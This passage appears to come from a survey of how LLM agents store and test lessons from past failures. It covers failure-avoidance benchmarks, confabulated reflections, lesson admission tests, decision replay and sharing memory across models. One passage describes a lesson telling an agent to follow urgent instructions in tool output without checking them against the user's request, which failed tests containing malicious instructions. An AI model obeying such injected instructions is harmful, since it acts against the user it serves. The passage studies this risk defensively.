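The second half of BenchTrace tests what agents do after they have seen a failure. An agent first processes a recorded episode that contains a certain type of failure, and may then process other episodes without that type. It next takes over a test episode just before a failure of the same type occurred. The failure avoidance rate (FAR) is the share of test cases in which the agent avoids that failure:

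FAR = test cases in which the agent avoids the failure / all test cases

A program decides whether the agent avoided the original mistake. For errors at a single step, the agent fails the test if any later action produces the same response from the environment as the original mistake. For failures of strategy, such as going in circles, the program compares the responses over a stretch of steps and counts the failure as avoided if fewer than half of the original responses recur. Huang and colleagues checked 180 of these decisions against the judgments of a human and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 132 cases where the human and Claude agreed, the program matched their judgment 81.8% of the time (88.6% for single-step errors and 74.2% for failures of strategy). It may do worse on the 48 harder cases left out of this comparison.

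An agent can also avoid an old failure and still do badly, because it may make a new mistake instead. In BabyAI, an agent that retrieves similar past episodes avoided the old failure in 40.5% of cases but won only 8.9% of its games. An agent with another memory design, ReMem, avoided it in 14.6% of cases and won 33.5% of its games. Agents also don't always avoid a failure because of a lesson. On Jericho, an agent without any memory avoided the target failure 30.1% of the time, compared with 31.9% for an agent with Reflexion's memory.

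For their key result, Huang and colleagues compared whether the model had correctly answered the three questions about the earlier episode with whether the agent then avoided the failure in the test. They did this for operation failures, which are errors at a single step.

| Correct so far | Test cases | FAR if correct | FAR for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,302 | 0.385 | 0.250 |
| Detection and localization | 745 | 0.346 | 0.396 |
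| All three | 363 | 0.485 | 0.373 |

Agents avoided the failure more often when all three answers were correct, and the difference is far larger than chance would explain. Being correct only as far as the location did not help. The table understates this because the 745 cases in the second row include the 363 in the third. Agents avoided the failure in about 258 of the 745 cases and about 176 of the 363, so they avoided it in about 82 of the 382 cases with the right location but the wrong diagnosis, a rate of about 0.21.

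Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows where a failure happened but not why has nothing to act on and may be misled. A lesson that identifies the right step but gives the wrong reason could well make the agent change the wrong thing. But the result is a correlation, and some failures may be easy to locate but hard to explain and hard to avoid, whatever the lesson contains. Giving the same agent a correct and an incorrect diagnosis of the same failure would distinguish these explanations.

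BenchTrace also varies distance, the number of episodes the agent processes before the test. Only the first contains the relevant failure. These are the avoidance rates on Jericho with Qwen3-32B when the first episode and the test come from the same recording:

| Agent | Distance 1 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 23.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| Reflexion | 26.7% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
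| EvoTest | 48.1% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| ReMem | 37.0% | 35.7% | 36.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons as unrelated episodes accumulate. But ReAct's success rate (top row) also falls at distance 10, even though ReAct stores nothing it could forget. The test cases at that distance must be harder or very few; one success in twelve would give 8.3%. EvoTest's lead over ReAct shrinks from about 25 percentage points to 8, which is consistent with some forgetting. ReMem, which selects and condenses what it stores, keeps its lead.

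The other variable, proximity, is whether the earlier episode is the same recording as the test, a different attempt at the same subtask, or an episode from another subtask. At distance 1, EvoTest's lead over ReAct falls from 25 points to 6 and then 3, while ReMem's stays between 13 and 14. Some lessons are evidently too tied to one episode. One reflection from a detective game was that the restaurant is a trap and the agent should always go north from the chief's office. A more general one was to examine any object that a character hands over. With lessons from another subtask, all six memory designs scored slightly below ReAct, an early sign that lessons can do harm outside their scope.

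### False diagnoses that persist

A wrong diagnosis in a memory store can influence many later attempts. Dixit and colleagues use the term "memory confabulation" for when an agent stores a false account of the task or its failure and keeps acting on it, even though the correct task description appears at the start of every attempt. They looked for it in published logs of Reflexion, which used gpt-3.5-turbo.

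To find cases, they measured how often reflections repeat. The reflection repetition rate (RRR) for a task is

RRR = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / (all reflections − 1)

Two reflections count as near copies if a program that compares their characters scores their similarity at 0.85 or more out of 1. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" if at least half of its reflections after the first are near copies of earlier ones. Of the 50 household tasks in ALFWorld that needed at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memories. Those 16 tasks took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, against 1.5 for the others.

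They then checked whether the reflections for each frozen task named the target object, such as a mug. As a working definition, they counted a reflection as confabulated if it did not. None of the 121 reflections named the right object. For one task, putting a cooled mug in a coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

Neither measure establishes that a diagnosis is false. An agent would have an RRR of 1 if it correctly wrote "Renew the login before exporting" after every failure, and an RRR of 0 if it invented a new cause each time. The strong correlation between repetition and the number of trials (0.808) also arises partly because an agent that succeeds on its second attempt has written only one reflection and had no chance to repeat itself.

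Whether a reflection names the right object is also a weak test of whether it explains the failure. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection can name the right object and still misdiagnose the failure. For example, "I could not find the mug because I searched the wrong room" names the mug even if the room was not the problem. A correct explanation can also leave the object out, as "There was no lamp on that desk" could in a task involving a mug. If an agent's reflections never named the right object, that would still be a serious failure, but one of understanding the task, which comes before diagnosis.

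The measures diverged widely with gpt-4o-mini, a newer model. All 142 of its reflections on the same 16 tasks named the right object, yet the average RRR fell only from 0.64 to 0.53, and the agent solved just two tasks. It also made new kinds of mistakes. On one task, it copied the numbered plans from its reflections into the action field, and the environment returned "Nothing happens" at every step. When Dixit and colleagues gave it more detailed feedback, it wrote commands such as "check shelf 1 for book", which the simulation does not accept.

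### Whether the memory did harm

To find out whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with gpt-3.5-turbo, wiping the memory store before each attempt. The agent failed all ten attempts at 14 of the tasks and solved the other two immediately, so the test found that the reflections did harm in 2 of 16 cases. Dixit and colleagues attribute the 14 failures to the model's limited ability.

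Even the two cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A Reflexion agent has no reflections on its first attempt, so the failed first attempt in the original logs was also made without memory. The new first attempt succeeded under the same condition, so the difference must come from chance or from some change in the model or setup. The many later failures in the original logs do suggest that the reflections held the agent back, but only repeated runs with and without reflections could confirm this.

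The paper's figures for the original runs also conflict. According to the text and the summary row of a table, the agent solved none of the 16 tasks with its reflections. But the same table lists between 2 and 14 trials to solve each task, with 12 of the 16 at ten or fewer. These numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections. The totals would match if the agent had written one reflection after each failed attempt and then succeeded. If so, the agent eventually solved all 16 tasks with its memory and then failed 14 of them without it, and the comparison would favour keeping the reflections for most tasks.

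It would also be strange for an agent to solve a mug task after looking for a tomato 14 times. One possible explanation is that some logs were matched to the wrong tasks. Dixit and colleagues took the target objects from the names of game files, so pairing a log with the wrong file would make accurate reflections look confabulated. Comparing each reflection with the task sentence in its own trajectory would show whether this happened. Until someone makes that comparison, the count of 0 out of 121 is less certain than it appears.

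### Why pass/fail feedback invites invented causes

Dixit and colleagues offer a plausible reason for false diagnoses. An agent that receives only a pass/fail verdict learns that it failed but not why. In a 30-step household task, the cause could be any of those steps or one the agent never took. The reflection prompt still requires an explanation, so the model writes one that sounds likely. A failed unit test leaves fewer possibilities because it gives an input and the expected output. The agent can trace that input through its code to see where the result goes wrong.

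Their comparison across benchmarks fits this idea. Memories froze on 82% of the WebShop tasks they examined and 32% of the ALFWorld tasks, both with pass/fail feedback, but on only 17% of the programming problems in HumanEval, where the agent sees test results. In the frozen WebShop memories, 56% of reflections described the mistake ("I clicked the wrong item") without identifying the size, colour or price limit the agent had missed. But shopping, housework and programming differ in many ways besides feedback. The fourth figure, 46% for the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, is not comparable because "frozen" there means the agent never answered correctly. The RRR of 0.059 in the same row appears to be the rate at which the agent corrected wrong answers.

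A better test changes the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. Dixit and colleagues did this by using a program to extract the failed actions from each trajectory and insert them into the reflection prompt. On the 16 household tasks, the share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, RRR fell to 0.10, and the agent solved three tasks, one more than without memory. The new prompt also restated the task and instructed the model to name exact objects, which could explain the 86% even if the model's diagnoses were no better.

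On four programming problems, the same method gave the agent the type of error and the failing test, which narrows down the cause but leaves the agent to find it. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on the first attempt and wrote no reflections, which counted as zero. On the two problems where it still wrote reflections, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. It had originally solved one of these but now failed it. On the other, a search for the zero of a function, the original agent had written nine times that its code did not update the search bounds, without working out which input caused the endless loop. The text lists a third problem, HumanEval/84, as failed, but the table lists it as solved.

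Stronger evidence comes from *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms that break problems into parts. Of the 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with a reflection solved 94, while starting afresh solved 67. The advantage was greatest when the feedback named the defect. After a judge rejected the agent's method and gave reasons, the next attempt passed that check in 42 of 44 cases with reflection and 40 of 101 without. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed by missing the target value, and the feedback then gave no further detail. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection and 76 without. Luna had little room to improve, but the pattern fits the feedback hypothesis.

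Models also differ in how well they use detailed feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts at a programming problem with five successive attempts in which models received details of the failed tests. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 10.8 to 51.7 percentage points with feedback. On other tasks, critiques based on the grading criteria helped models repair far more errors. An agent at work rarely gets such critiques, because whoever writes them has to know what a correct answer requires.

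Improvement after a reflection does not show that the diagnosis was right. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that reflection raised every tested model's pass rate on an open-ended task, but the models repeated their original failure more often than chance would predict. A plain instruction to retry did about as well as two of the reflection prompts.

### Testing a diagnosis by changing one step

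A direct way to test a diagnosis is to act on it and see whether the failure disappears. The DoVer method does this for teams of agents. A model reads the log, attributes the failure to a step and writes a correction, either to the plan or to an instruction for another agent. The system then restores the state just before that step, applies the correction and continues from there. It repeats this three times for each correction.

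Ma and colleagues call a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. They tested 234 diagnoses across three sets of tasks, validating 49, partly validating 16 and refuting 46. The remaining 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not or did not follow the correction. In one case, the browsing agent had no command for jumping to the end of a page.

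One refuted diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file, so checking the diagnosis for faithfulness would have caught the error without a rerun.

A successful rerun shows that the correction was enough to avoid the failure, but it doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could repair the same run. Agents also sometimes succeed on a second try by chance. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), an agent without reflections solved 36% of questions on the first attempt and 50% after retries. To separate a correct diagnosis from luck, an evaluator would also need to rerun the episode from the same point with nothing changed.

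For the export lesson, that means returning to the moment of the first failure, with the login still expired, and continuing separately with the same file, with the file split, and with a renewed login. Only the third attempt should succeed. Restoring that moment is difficult. Ma and colleagues had to add checkpoints to both agent frameworks they used, because a log of messages was not enough to resume a run. An agent working with a live service usually cannot return the service to an earlier state, and the login may already be valid again by the time the agent writes its lesson.

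## Where a lesson helps and where it does harm

Even a correct diagnosis can produce a useless or harmful lesson. To measure a lesson's effect, an evaluator runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the lesson and compares the verifier's scores. The run without the lesson keeps the rest of the store, whereas a no-memory baseline removes the whole store.

### Four groups of test cases

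Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, made this comparison for lessons that agents write after single episodes. They define the effect of a lesson *u* on a group of tasks *C* as

Δ(*u*, *C*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ [J(Θ ⊕ *u*, *x*) − J(Θ, *x*)]

The sum runs over every task *x* in the group, and |*C*| is the number of tasks. Θ is the agent with its current model and memory, and Θ ⊕ *u* is the same agent with the lesson added to its memory. J is the verifier's score for the agent on a task, from 0 to 1, averaged over repeated runs if the agent's behaviour varies. If the verifier only marks tasks as solved or failed, an effect of 0.2 means the lesson raises the success rate by 20 percentage points.

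The study always gave the agent the lesson, so Δ measures the effect of reading the lesson, whether or not a working system would retrieve it. The result also depends on what else is in the store. If two lessons give the same advice, removing only one may not change the result, even though removing both would.

Tang and colleagues calculate the effect separately for four groups:

- Source replay repeats the original task, with small variations that leave the solution the same.
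- Near transfer uses tasks with the same underlying pattern but different wording, names or settings.
- Boundary cases look like the original task, but the lesson should not apply to them.
- Archived successes are tasks that the agent has already solved.

Boundary harm is the drop in the average score on boundary cases, and archive harm is the drop on archived successes. Each counts as zero if its average rises.

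Boundary cases are the hardest to choose because the evaluator has to know where the lesson should stop applying. In the export example, an evaluator who shared the belief that large files fail might not think to include a large file with an expired login.

### The export lesson in numbers

Suppose an evaluator knows the real cause and tests the lesson "Large files fail, so split them first." The numbers here are invented:

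| Group | Tasks | Solved without the lesson | Solved with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source replay | The same export with a valid login | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Near transfer | Large exports from other services, some with real size limits | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.20 |
| Boundary cases | Large exports that must stay in one piece, or that fail because a login has expired | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −0.30 |
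| Archived successes | Routine exports and reports | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | −0.05 |

Whether this lesson appears to help depends on the mix of tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks were like the near-transfer cases, 20 were like the boundary cases and 20 were routine, the agent would gain 12 successes and lose 7. Its success rate would rise by 5 points, but this average would not show the 7 losses. If the mix were instead 25 near-transfer tasks, 25 boundary cases and 50 routine tasks, the agent would gain 5 successes and lose 10, and its success rate would fall by 5 points.

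An average can also hide harm within a group. If successes fall from 8 to 5 out of 10 tasks, the lesson may have caused three failures, or five failures and two new successes. Boundary harm is 0.3 in both cases because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. Counting only the losses would give 0.3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Few studies check how lessons affect tasks an agent could already solve. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, did so for Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. Their agents handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each. Without lessons, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of runs and solved 13 of the tasks at least once. With lessons drawn from corrected failures, it succeeded in 17.0% of runs but solved only 10 of those 13 tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute the loss to chance, which is plausible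 because, without lessons, Mistral had solved only about three tasks in all four runs. They also note that a rule general enough to help with other tasks can cause mistakes in a situation that looks similar.

### Broad lessons, many lessons and narrower scope

Many of the lessons Tang and colleagues tested raised scores on near-transfer tasks but lowered them on boundary cases. To see what the harmful lessons had in common, they rated how specific each lesson was from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for lessons that included conditions, triggers or exceptions. Broad lessons did substantially more harm than specific ones, both on boundary cases and on tasks the agent had already solved.

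This is only a correlation, and agents may write broader lessons about episodes they understand less well. A further experiment changed the lessons' scope directly. When a lesson helped on near transfer but harmed boundary cases, the researchers looked at the failures and added a condition to exclude such cases. Many of the narrower lessons kept much of their benefit and did less harm.

However, Tang and colleagues retested these lessons on the same cases they had used to write the conditions, so the result shows only that a narrower scope could separate helpful cases from harmful ones in that set. New cases might need different conditions. A narrower export lesson might be "Split the file if the service states a size limit and the file exceeds it." That would keep the gains on services with real limits and avoid most of the boundary failures, but it could still spoil an export that has to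 stay in one piece.

The researchers also added lessons one at a time and measured the agent's average score on a fixed set of other tasks. They compared storing every lesson, storing only those that improved the source episode, and storing a safe subset chosen using the test results. A working agent would not have those results, so the safe subset serves as an upper bound. Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept only those that improved the source episode. That filter is weak because the source episode contains no boundary cases. In a later experiment, an agent that stored every lesson improved at first, then got worse as its store grew.

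### Testing a lesson before storing it

These results led Tang and colleagues to a rule for admitting lessons to the store. A model first rewrites each lesson as a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a verifier. The agent then tries the lesson temporarily, and three measurements decide whether it stays:

| Measure | Test cases | Calculation | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|
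| Gain | 8 tasks where the lesson should help | Average change in score | At least 0.03 |
| Falsification rate | 16 tasks chosen to expose failures | Share in which the score falls or the expected effect does not occur | At most 5% |
| Regression damage | 16 solved tasks | Average loss, with improvements counted as zero | At most 0.01 |

A single failure in 16 falsification tests is a 6.25% failure rate, which is enough to block a lesson. These tests include cases near the edge of the lesson's condition, similar tasks outside it, previously solved tasks, and decoys that look right but need different behaviour. With up to eight tests per lesson, choosing cases to fit the lesson exposed about twice as many harmful lessons as choosing them at random.

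The export lesson's gain of 0.20 would be high enough to pass. But the lesson would fail at least 3 of 10 boundary tests, a falsification rate of at least 30%, and its regression damage would be 0.05. The rule would call for rejecting the lesson or trying to narrow its scope.

In one run, the rule admitted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected 101 others that had enough gain, which a rule based only on gain would have stored. On average, those 101 failed 22.8% of their falsification tests and had regression damage of 4.85%. The admitted lessons failed an average of 1.28% of theirs. Under the default settings, an admitted lesson cannot fail any of its 16 tests, so the 1.28% figure probably comes from a different or larger set of tests.

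The researchers then removed parts of the rule to see what each contributed. Without falsification tests, the share of stored lessons that lowered scores on other tasks rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Success on WebArena's website tasks fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%, so the success rate alone would have given little sign that harmful lessons had almost tripled. When a language model's judgement replaced the verifier, 9.4% of stored lessons were harmful.

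One lesson from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, advised the agent to edit the existing calendar event instead of creating a new one whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". The lesson produced a gain of 10.4 percentage points but failed 3 of 16 falsification tests. The agent also followed it when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or only a change to a reminder. A narrower version applied only if exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. Its gain was smaller, at 7.6 points, but it passed all 16 new falsification tests, and regression damage fell from 2.7% to 0.8%.

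Narrowing does not always work. Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several target tasks but failed 5 of 16 falsification tests, some of which contained malicious instructions. The system found no condition that cleanly separated the useful cases from the dangerous ones, so it rejected the lesson. An evaluator who measured only how many ordinary tasks the agent completed would have missed this safety risk.

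The method needs a reliable verifier for every test. Running 40 test cases with and without the lesson takes 80 episodes for each candidate, or more if the evaluator repeats runs. The tests also have to resemble the agent's later work. Tang and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for a stricter version of the rule, but it covers only tasks drawn from the same distribution as the tests, so it does not cover an expired login if nobody thinks to test one.

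### Replaying the decision behind a lesson

Testing a lesson on one past decision takes fewer resources. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Anchor, in which the agent reviews a finished trajectory and picks up to five important steps. For each one, it judges whether the action was good or bad and writes a short lesson. Anchor then restores the exact text the agent had before that action and calculates the probability of each available action with and without the lesson. The agent does not carry out any action, so the test needs no working environment.

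Anchor measures how far the lesson shifts the probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. Most of the 2,785 lessons that Yin and colleagues tested on ALFWorld household tasks barely changed the probabilities. The others pushed the agent in all four possible directions:

| Agent's judgement of the original action | Lesson makes it more likely | Lesson makes it less likely |
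|---|---|---|
| Good | Right direction | Wrong direction |
| Bad | Wrong direction | Right direction |

Lessons with similar wording can have opposite effects. In one task, the agent had to look at an alarm clock under a desk lamp, and going to desk 1 was a good first move because both objects were there. The lesson that going to desk 1 takes the agent to the target objects raised the probability of a "go to" action from 0.835 to 0.995. Another lesson, which began "You have successfully navigated to desk 1" and included advice to check for the clock, lowered the probability to 0.148 and made looking around the most likely action. The agent had not yet moved, so the opening statement would have been true only one step later. This harmful lesson also shifted the probabilities more, by 0.375 bits compared with 0.074, so it would have scored higher on a test of influence alone.

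In another case, the agent had to heat an apple. It opened the microwave and put the apple inside, but ran out of steps without using the available "heat" command. A lesson advising it to heat the apple directly reduced the probability of opening the microwave from 0.935 to 0.005 and raised the probability of heating the apple from 0.060 to 0.988. The replay shows that the lesson changed the decision as intended, but it does not show whether the agent would then have completed the task.

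To find out whether the filter improved later performance, Yin and colleagues tested several versions on 402 other ALFWorld tasks, using the model Qwen3.5-27B. The agent solved 61.2% without memory and 73.4% when it stored every lesson. Removing lessons with little influence raised the success rate only to 74.9%. Anchor's full filter, which also checks direction, raised it to 96.3%.

This is strong evidence that the direction check produces a better store, but not that every stored lesson helps. The agent also reads its earlier lessons while working on the tasks that produce new ones, so the check changes which experiences it has and which lessons it writes later. Some of the gain may come from these changes.

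### Influence and benefit

A lesson has influence if it changes what the agent does, and it has benefit if the change leads to better outcomes. At a single decision, the benefit is

Σ [P₁(*a*) − P₀(*a*)] Q(*a*)

where P₀(*a*) and P₁(*a*) are the probabilities of action *a* without and with the lesson, and Q(*a*) is the average result the agent would get if it took that action and then continued as usual. The sum covers all available actions.

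Yin and colleagues give an example with two actions, one leading to a result of 1 and the other to 0. Without a lesson, the agent chooses each half the time. One lesson raises the probability of the better action to 75%, and another lowers it to 25%. Both shift the probabilities by the same amount, about 0.049 bits, but the first raises the expected result by 0.25 and the second lowers it by 0.25.

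The example also shows a weakness in Anchor's threshold, which keeps the store small but can discard useful lessons. A lesson that supports a good action has to shift the probabilities by at least 0.05 bits, so Anchor would narrowly reject the helpful lesson here.

Anchor relies on the agent to judge, from the trajectory and the final result, whether the original action was good or bad, and does not measure Q. If the agent misjudges the action, Anchor can approve a lesson because the lesson pushes the agent the wrong way.

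The export lesson would probably pass. The agent would likely judge the split good because both halves went through, and the lesson would make another split more likely, which is the right direction under Anchor. But once the login is valid again, the lesson influences the decision without improving the result.

Anchor also tests a lesson only in the situation that produced it, so it cannot detect boundary harm, which by definition happens in other situations. In ALFWorld, it scores only the first word or word fragment of each action. It therefore cannot distinguish "take apple 1" from "take mug 2", and a lesson could pass while making the agent pick up the wrong object.

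Source-decision replay is therefore useful for discarding lessons that have no influence or that push against the agent's own judgement. Showing that a lesson helps still requires running full episodes with and without it.

### Lessons written by another model

Companies often run agents on several models and may want them to share one memory store. This changes the reader of a lesson, while near transfer changes the task. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, tested it with two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model worked without lessons, with lessons from its own trajectories, and with lessons from the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. MATH500 and GSM8K contain mathematics problems, and MBPP and HumanEval contain programming problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

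| Model reading the lessons | Source of lessons | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Itself | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-32B | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.4 | 73.0 | 37.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Itself | 29.2 | 63.2 | 47.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B | 18.8 | 56.6 | 35.8 | 34.1 |

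The larger model's lessons lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's scores below its no-memory baseline on MATH500 and HumanEval. They lowered Llama's scores below its baseline on every benchmark except HumanEval, with a loss of 16.4 points on GSM8K. The same lessons helped the model that wrote them on all four benchmarks, so testing them only on that model would not have predicted the harm to the other two.

Chang and colleagues attribute this to lessons mixing knowledge about the task with the writer's habits and preferred methods. A small model may be unable to carry out a strategy that works for a larger one. But Llama's own lessons also lowered its GSM8K score by 9.8 points, so more than half of its loss there could come from reading lessons of this kind, whichever model wrote them. The drop for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 was only 8 questions in 500.

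The proposed remedy compares a preferred attempt at a problem, usually the strongest model's, with other models' attempts. The lesson records what the preferred attempt did right and what the others did wrong. These lessons raised both small models above their baselines on all four benchmarks. On HumanEval, comparing several attempts by the same model raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 42.7% to 73.3%, and adding another model raised it only to 74.4%. Adding the second model helped more on MATH500, where the score rose from 58.4% to 67.0%. Comparing attempts evidently explains part of the improvement, whether or not it removes one model's habits.

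Lessons can also transfer well between newer models. Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 read each other's finished lesson stores on the banking tasks. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4%, even though Claude's lessons came from a much weaker model.

The two studies tested different things, however. Chang and colleagues used mathematics problems that had not contributed to the lessons. Tablan and colleagues used the same 97 tasks to write the lessons and to test the reader, and the writer had received the verified solution after each failure, so their result is closer to source replay with a different model. The lessons also differed in content. A bank's rule about which action a request requires is a fact the reader may lack, whereas advice on how to approach a mathematics problem depends more on what the reader can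 already do.

Other recent results also favour sharing. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models develop skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts. They kept a change to a skill only if it improved performance on a separate set of tasks. Qwen-3.5-9B solved 70.2% of ALFWorld tasks with a skill from a larger model and 63.4% with its own. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) compares skills developed from one model's trajectories with skills that combine several models' experience. The combined skills scored 73.1%, while the single-model skills scored between 36.0% and 59.4%.

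A transferred lesson also helps little when the model reading it already does well. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons developed on another model raised Claude Opus 5's score by 15.6 points on simulated shop requests but only one point on airline requests, where it scored almost 90% without them. Model size did not predict the benefit on the shop tasks, where the smallest model gained 13.4 points and three larger ones had no measurable gain.

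Applying a lesson to a different task can do more harm than giving it to a different model. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) reports that lessons about recognising unanswerable questions transferred much better between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B than to another dataset. In BenchTrace, agents using lessons from another subtask performed slightly worse than an agent without memory. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), lessons from other domains helped coding agents overall, but one agent applied a file-writing routine for the language R to a C++ task, where it did not work.

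The mismatch can be much less obvious than a change of programming language. *Managing Procedural Memory* also tested a skill for handling PDF files in two professional roles. Managers used it to prepare executive summaries, and data scientists used it to extract data. Developing the skill within a role raised scores by 11.7 points for managers and 6.2 for data scientists, but using either role's version in the other role lowered scores. A scope of "tasks with PDF files" would have covered both roles, so a safe scope would also have to state what the user needs the file for.

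## Whether a useful lesson also has to be true

Tests of transfer and harm measure how a lesson affects an agent's performance, not whether its explanation is correct. For example, Tang and colleagues propose an admission rule that does not require a stored lesson to include the cause of the original failure. If a lesson can pass every test without a correct diagnosis, it is unclear why a false diagnosis should matter.

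### The argument from usefulness

The argument that it does not matter has three premises:

1. Lessons exist to improve what an agent does later.
2. Evaluators can measure that improvement by running tasks with and without the lesson.
3. Once they know the improvement, finding out whether the lesson is true adds nothing.

It follows that usefulness is all the validity a lesson needs.

The argument that a useful lesson need not be true is strongest when "useful" covers every task the agent will face, including those where the lesson could do harm, and counts cost and safety as well as success. Suppose one lesson reads "Renew the login before exporting, because logins expire" and another reads "Renew the login before exporting, because the server favours recent visitors". If both make the agent act the same way in every situation, its operator has no reason to run an experiment to find out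 which explanation is true. People also follow rules of this kind, such as treating every gun as loaded, which prevents accidents even though many guns are not loaded.

Usefulness is also easier to check than truth. Testing whether a diagnosis is true requires reproducing the failure and changing one thing at a time, whereas a verifier can check usefulness by scoring the agent's ordinary work. The system that Tang and colleagues built keeps recording violations of a lesson after storing it, and stops retrieving the lesson once the violations pass a threshold. It can therefore drop a false lesson that begins to fail, even if nobody learns why it failed.

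### Objections and replies

One objection to the premise about purpose is that developers also read stored notes, to find faults in a service. An engineer who reads "large files fail" may spend a day looking for a size limit that does not exist. A defender can reply that the engineer's search is also a later action, so the lost day counts against the lesson. This reply is consistent with the premise, but benchmarks score only the agent's tasks, so their measure of usefulness omits the engineer's lost time.

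The premise about measurement is weaker, because any measurement covers only a sample of tasks and its score may reward the wrong thing. Tang and colleagues conclude that improvement on the target tasks is not a reliable enough reason to store a lesson, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety. Even with better scores, adding more tasks still requires someone to choose them, and as with the boundary cases for the export lesson, that choice depends on beliefs about why the lesson works.

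Truth adds nothing to a lesson whose effects are known in every situation. But nobody knows all the effects of a working agent's lessons, so the truth of a lesson can still be a reason to expect it to work where nobody has tried it. This seems to make truth a means to usefulness rather than a separate requirement, but evaluators still have to care about truth whenever their tests are incomplete.

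### True lessons, useful and useless

The lesson "Renew an expired login before exporting" is both true and useful, so both sides would keep it. Such lessons are probably common, since agents in BenchTrace avoided a failure more often after diagnosing it correctly.

One of ExpeL's rules, "Double-check the final answer", is sound advice that may have no effect. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered agents' stored experience to test whether the agents relied on it. They relied on raw trajectories but often overlooked or misread condensed lessons. The paper attributes this partly to vague wording and partly to tasks the model could handle with what it already knew.

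*The Compliance Trap* (2026) found a related pattern in browser tasks where the model had no strong preference of its own. Agents adopted conflicting advice 25 to 41 percentage points more often than helpful advice. The conflicting advice always proposed something new, whereas the helpful advice often recommended what the model would have done anyway. A true lesson can therefore have no effect on the agent's behaviour, and a lesson that agents readily adopt may be a bad one. The usefulness argument is right in this case, because a true lesson that has no effect only takes up space in the model's input.

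### A false lesson that works by accident

The export lesson, "Large files fail, so split them first", can be useful even though its diagnosis is false. Suppose the background process renews an expired login within two minutes, and splitting a large file takes three. An agent that splits first will always export with a valid login. If three of ten large exports begin with an expired login, this agent completes all ten, while an agent without the lesson completes seven. The lesson causes the gain of 30 percentage points, although waiting three minutes would work just as well.

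If the company then moves the agent to a faster machine, where splitting takes 20 seconds, the same three exports fail again, and the lesson does not explain why. Small files with an expired login were failing all along, because the lesson does not cover them. Someone could have predicted both problems from the true cause, but not from the ten successful exports alone.

Agents also follow accidental rules in experiments. In a case study from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory of arithmetic problems linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. On a new problem, the agent recognised that the right answer was 61 but still doubled it and answered 122. In another case, it reached the correct answer, 10, and then multiplied it by 12 after reading stored problems that always used the phrase "per dozen". The agent had found the correct answer to both problems, so the errors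 came from the memory.

In the export example, the false lesson works better than an empty store for as long as splitting is slow. Dixit and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that storing confident but wrong beliefs is worse than having no memory on the tasks those beliefs affect. But the false lesson's success depends on a coincidence the agent does not know about.

### True memories that make answers worse

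*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether accurate and relevant memories can lower the quality of a model's answers. (*The Compliance Trap* uses the same name for a separate set of browser tasks.) The researchers designed the cases by hand, used GPT-5.4 to expand them into conversations of 18 to 40 turns, and filtered the results with software and human experts. Each conversation establishes a habit, moves on to unrelated topics, and ends with a question that the habit does not fit. The question can be answered without the conversation, so a model that sees only the question provides a fair baseline.

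The 1,050 cases fall into four categories:

- Cognitive bias (350 cases): a method that worked on earlier problems does not suit the new one.
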